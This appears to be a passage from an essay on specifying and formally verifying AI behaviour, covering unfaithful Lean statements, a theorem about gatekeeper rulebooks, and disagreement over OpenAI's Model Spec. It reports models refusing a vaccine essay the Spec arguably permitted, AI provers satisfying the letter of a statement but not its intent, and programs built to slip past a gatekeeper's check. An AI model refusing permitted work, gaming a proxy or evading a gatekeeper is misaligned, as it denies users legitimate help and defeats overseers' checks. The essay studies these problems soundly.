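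A proxy can also fail once a system optimises for it, even in mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems, that researchers use to test AI provers. A prover succeeds when Lean's kernel accepts its proof, but acceptance is only a proxy for answering the mathematician's question. For example, if a prover has to fill in the answer to "what is 1/2 × 2?" and nothing fixes the kind of number, it can use natural numbers, where Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, and correctly prove that the answer is 0. If asked for the smallest number with some property, it might answer "the smallest number with that property", which is true but useless. The project now fixes the kind of number in advance, but someone still has to judge whether an accepted answer is meaningful.

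### A theorem about rulebooks

Even if people settled all of these value judgements, they might be unable to tell which programs comply. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- the programs are in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory;
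- the requirement concerns only what a program visibly does;
- the gatekeeper's rulebook is finite, and every program it covers has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Pérez-Acle asks whether a rulebook could cover every compliant program and no others, and whether a second could do the same for noncompliant programs.

| Requirement | Can a rulebook cover exactly the violators? | Can a rulebook cover exactly the compliant programs? |
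|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | yes | no |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | yes | yes, but checking can take about T steps |

The proof for the safe relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Given any program M, we can build a second program that runs M silently and opens the safe if M stops. The second program is safe exactly when M never stops. If a rulebook could certify every safe program and no unsafe ones, we could run M while searching for a certificate that the second program is safe. Either we would see M stop, or the search would eventually find a certificate, showing that M never stops. We could therefore determine, for every program, whether it stops, which contradicts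 Turing's result.

M could be a search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The second program is then safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. One participant in the *Why Theorems?* discussion was willing to switch on an AI whose safety depended on the conjecture in the same way.

A similar construction works for the duty to answer every request. On request number n, one program runs M for n steps, then answers if M is still running and hangs if M has stopped. This program answers every request if and only if M never stops, so no rulebook can cover all and only the programs that always answer. A second program ignores the request, runs M, and answers once M stops. It violates the duty if and only if M never stops, so no rulebook can cover all and only the programs that violate the duty either.

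Even a longer rulebook, if it is sound, will fail to certify some safe programs. For any sound rulebook, someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the program searches forever and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure.

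A time limit of T steps makes every case decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps. But a program can run the gatekeeper's check on itself and, if time remains, do the opposite of what the check predicts. A check that is always right must therefore take about T steps on some programs, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox.

### What the theorem leaves possible

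The theorem rules out a single sound rulebook that covers every safe program. It does not affect the engineers' proof about the dispenser, because each safe program has some sound rulebook that covers it, since the rulebook could consist of just that program's name.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can work without such a rulebook. Let P be the set of compliant programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P. Some systems already work this way. For example, the eBPF verifier in operating systems admits only the extension programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

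The mathematics takes O as given, so people have to decide which harmless programs they can do without. In a hospital, a gatekeeper that rejects a safe but unusual program may leave a patient untreated. The theorem also takes the forbidden operation as given. Pérez-Acle points out that this operation is a specified event, not a model of harm, and leaves aside whose values the rules should encode.

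The obstacle is rare among ordinary programs. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. Programs written to defeat a particular check got past every check that didn't use the whole time limit. The result therefore matters most when the AI system writing the programs might be trying to get past the gatekeeper, which is also when people most want a guarantee.

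### Specifications in ordinary language

Developers of general-purpose systems mostly describe the behaviour they want in English. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, is long enough that Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, divided an earlier version into 225 clauses to test models against it. OpenAI also keeps revising it. The company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August, and it published a larger one on 29 October, so a committee that had approved the July text would have had to review it twice more by November.

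According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October version of the Model Spec is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers build products within them, and users direct the model within the limits that remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that root-level rules come only from the Spec itself, that users can explicitly override user-level principles, and that guidelines are weak defaults that context can override.

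This ordering ranks principles by who may override them. It doesn't settle conflicts between honesty and care when both have the same rank, and Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict. Assigning the ranks is also a value judgement. In October OpenAI moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, while the five values stayed the same.

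The Spec's bridge principle is roughly that a model behaves well if it follows the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A reader could accept all five values and still object to that goal.

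Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the Model Spec because the constitution emphasises character and virtue over rules of action. A document of this kind has fewer rules that could contradict one another. But where reviewers could look up whether a rule covers a case, they have to guess what a model of good character would do, and their idea of good character may differ from the model's.

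### Do readers agree about what the Spec requires?

Zhang and colleagues tested the Model Spec in 2025, when it was the only detailed specification that a developer had published. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Adding versions with more opinionated users brought the total to over 410,000 requests.

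Twelve models from four companies then answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them.

To connect these disagreements with the Spec, Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges read the whole document and decide whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five models failed this check on 0.7% of requests where their answers were similar and 9.7% of requests where they disagreed strongly. If a wide range of answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, one principle is to assume that users have good intentions, while others are to avoid helping with harm. When a request could serve either research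 or an attack, both agreeing and refusing seem to break one of these principles.

The judges often disagreed as well:

| Judge | Share of answers it flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% |
| o3 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% |

Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. The three had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 9.7% figure therefore depends heavily on how their verdicts are combined. It uses a majority vote, and rises to 49.4% if a flag from any one judge is enough.

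People would also disagree about some of these cases. In one, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories violated the requirement to be accurate. The other judge, o3, accepted the curriculum because nothing in it was false. The two judges agreed about the science but disagreed about whether "accurate" forbids omissions, which the Spec did not make clear.

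These figures overstate how often the Spec fails in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for dilemmas and the judges were AI models. Even if the text is consistent, all five models may fail because OpenAI trained them the same way. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, so some of the conflicts may be gone.

Guo and Wolfe, who work on the Spec at OpenAI, tested mostly everyday requests. They wrote 596 prompts for the 225 clauses and found compliance rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Each prompt came with a short note explaining what compliance meant in that case. Guo and Wolfe found that these notes made the AI grader's verdicts more accurate, although in theory the Spec alone should have been enough. So even for simple requests, someone had to add an interpretation to the document.

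### When a formal statement is unfaithful

Formal language removes much of this ambiguity, but its authors can still fail to write what they mean. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 unfaithful statements:

| Source of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the original, for example by leaving out a condition | 140 |
| Misunderstanding how Lean represents something | 103 |
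| Missing a convention that the original took for granted | 23 |
| Copying a mistake from a later account of the problem | 15 |
| Misreading Lean's grammar, such as where brackets belong | 9 |
| A mathematical error in the original | 1 |

One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. The contributors fixed it by checking coefficients only up to the highest power.

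These errors persist despite expert attention. An audit of 100 statements in one test set found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven changed the meaning slightly but left the problem at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the intended claim. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found similar mistakes in other collections, including 118 among the 371 problems in ProofNet (31.8%) and at least 58 among the 672 in PutnamBench (8.6%).

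Programs cannot yet do this checking reliably. Min and colleagues describe a checker that is right 98% of the time when it reports that two formal statements are equivalent, but it identifies only 48% of equivalent pairs. It also needs a correct formal statement to compare against, so it can't check whether that reference statement matches the English. People also disagree about what counts as the same statement. Someone who can do a certain integral in their head may see that a claim about it amounts to "1/4 is greater than 0", but most people would consider the two claims different.

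### Would reviewers catch the same error in a moral premise?

Test statements would probably catch some errors in formal statements of alignment. Singh's formal version of Kant has an error similar to the one in the polynomial definition: a misplaced "every" made the axiom prohibit even harmless acts. *Formal Conjectures* guards against such errors with 2,144 small test statements, almost all of them proved. Singh's version lacked a test that some harmless act is permissible, which requires only a moral judgement that nearly everyone shares.

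Mathematicians also get warnings that ethics committees lack. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and when one succeeds, reviewers mostly find that the problem was written down wrongly. A quick proof of a famous conjecture is suspicious because mathematicians know the conjecture is hard. But engineers hope to prove that their system meets its safety requirement. If the requirement is weaker than they intended, the proof gets easier and nobody has a reason to recheck the requirement. The three weakened statements in the audit are therefore the most worrying kind for AI safety, although they were the least common.

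Mathematicians can usually consult the original problem. After several attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems went wrong, contributors found that the problem needed extra conditions and rewrote the English version. A hospital can ask its director what "no more than the patient needs" means, but the answer will only reveal wording that misstates the director's intent, not a bad premise. A panel whose members all share the director's values could also approve a bad premise unanimously.

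### Is formal verification the wrong tool?

Some critics think these difficulties make verification a poor defence against the largest risks from AI. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports verification as one method among several but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that researchers overstate what it can do. Even a small neural network has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Guaranteed Safe AI requires a world model and a specification, but someone must then show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem to the model, and would prefer researchers to ask directly what could go wrong and why.

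The main example comes from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two advocates of provably safe AI, who want DNA synthesis machines to verify formally that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Defenders of verification can answer by choosing a narrower property. A machine that provably cannot make any pathogen on a list is much more realistic, and biologists can read the list. The value judgement is then small and visible, but the guarantee doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

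They can also leave the neural network unverified. An untrusted AI system could write an ordinary program and a proof that it meets its specification, and a small trusted checker could accept or reject the proof. This avoids both the need to verify billions of parameters and the finite-rulebook theorem, because engineers can insist on programs that are easy to verify. This answer has become stronger as AI systems have learned to produce major computer-checkable proofs, such as OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time. Someone still has to write the statement to be proved, which in that case came from *Formal Conjectures*.

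It is harder to specify that a program harms nobody anywhere. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to a hospital's database in another country, and the requests trigger an unknown bug that deletes patient records. To rule this out, the world model would need to describe every computer that the program might contact. It is more practical to verify that no sequence of requests can delete the database's records without authorisation. The specification then concerns one system, whose owners know what they want to protect.

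Proving that a system meets a specification works well for databases, cryptographic keys and locks. It offers little protection when an AI gives a patient bad advice or persuades a nurse to hand over a password, because nobody can write a comparable specification for a person. Hatfield-Dodds adds that verified tools will not replace general-purpose AI, since machine learning will remain better at some tasks, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says. People can therefore separate the value judgements from the proofs for many of the things around a general-purpose system, but much less well for the system itself.

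### What could reviewers do?

One remedy is a conservative specification that forbids anything doubtful. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on very small systems, a simple list that never admitted an unsafe system admitted 72% of the safe ones when systems had three states, but only 47% when they had five. For confidentiality, the share fell from 35% to 11%. More sophisticated lists would exclude fewer safe systems, and real software is not a random sample of tiny systems, so the trend matters more than the figures. The remedy also works only if refusing is safe. If the dispenser refuses whenever it is in doubt, dying patients with unusual symptoms will suffer most.

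Another possibility is to keep several specifications and require the system to satisfy all of them. This works well when the uncertainty is about wording. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to formalise one claim in several ways, and the engineers could prove that the dispenser stays within M both per calendar day and in any 24-hour period. But when a patient needs 60 milligrams, no dose satisfies both the director's limit and the doctor's demand for pain control.

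The hospital could assign each specification a probability of being right, such as 70% for the director's and 30% for the doctor's. If exceeding the limit would be a wrong of size 10 on the director's view, giving 60 milligrams has an expected wrong of 7. If leaving the patient in pain would be a wrong of size 20 on the doctor's view, stopping at 40 has an expected wrong of 6, so the machine should stop. If leaving the patient in pain were instead a wrong of size 25, the expected wrong of stopping would be 7.5, and the machine should give the larger dose. Neither specification contains a scale for comparing these wrongs, so somebody has to supply one, along with the probabilities. It may be better for the machine to ask a person whenever the specifications conflict, if someone can answer in time.

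AI help in finding disputed cases seems the most useful of these remedies, because it shows people what they need to decide without deciding for them. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no answer key, and the cases where models disagreed most were far more likely to reveal problems in the Spec. But at a minute each, the 70,000 requests that divided most of the models would take one reviewer about 29 working weeks, so reviewers would have to choose which to read first.

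Searching for disagreement between models also misses problems on which they agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals broke the Spec, which included an instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and a similar example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Many people would defend the refusals, because the Spec also included an instruction to be accurate. OpenAI needed to decide whether its models should write such essays, but a search for disagreement between these five would not have revealed the question.
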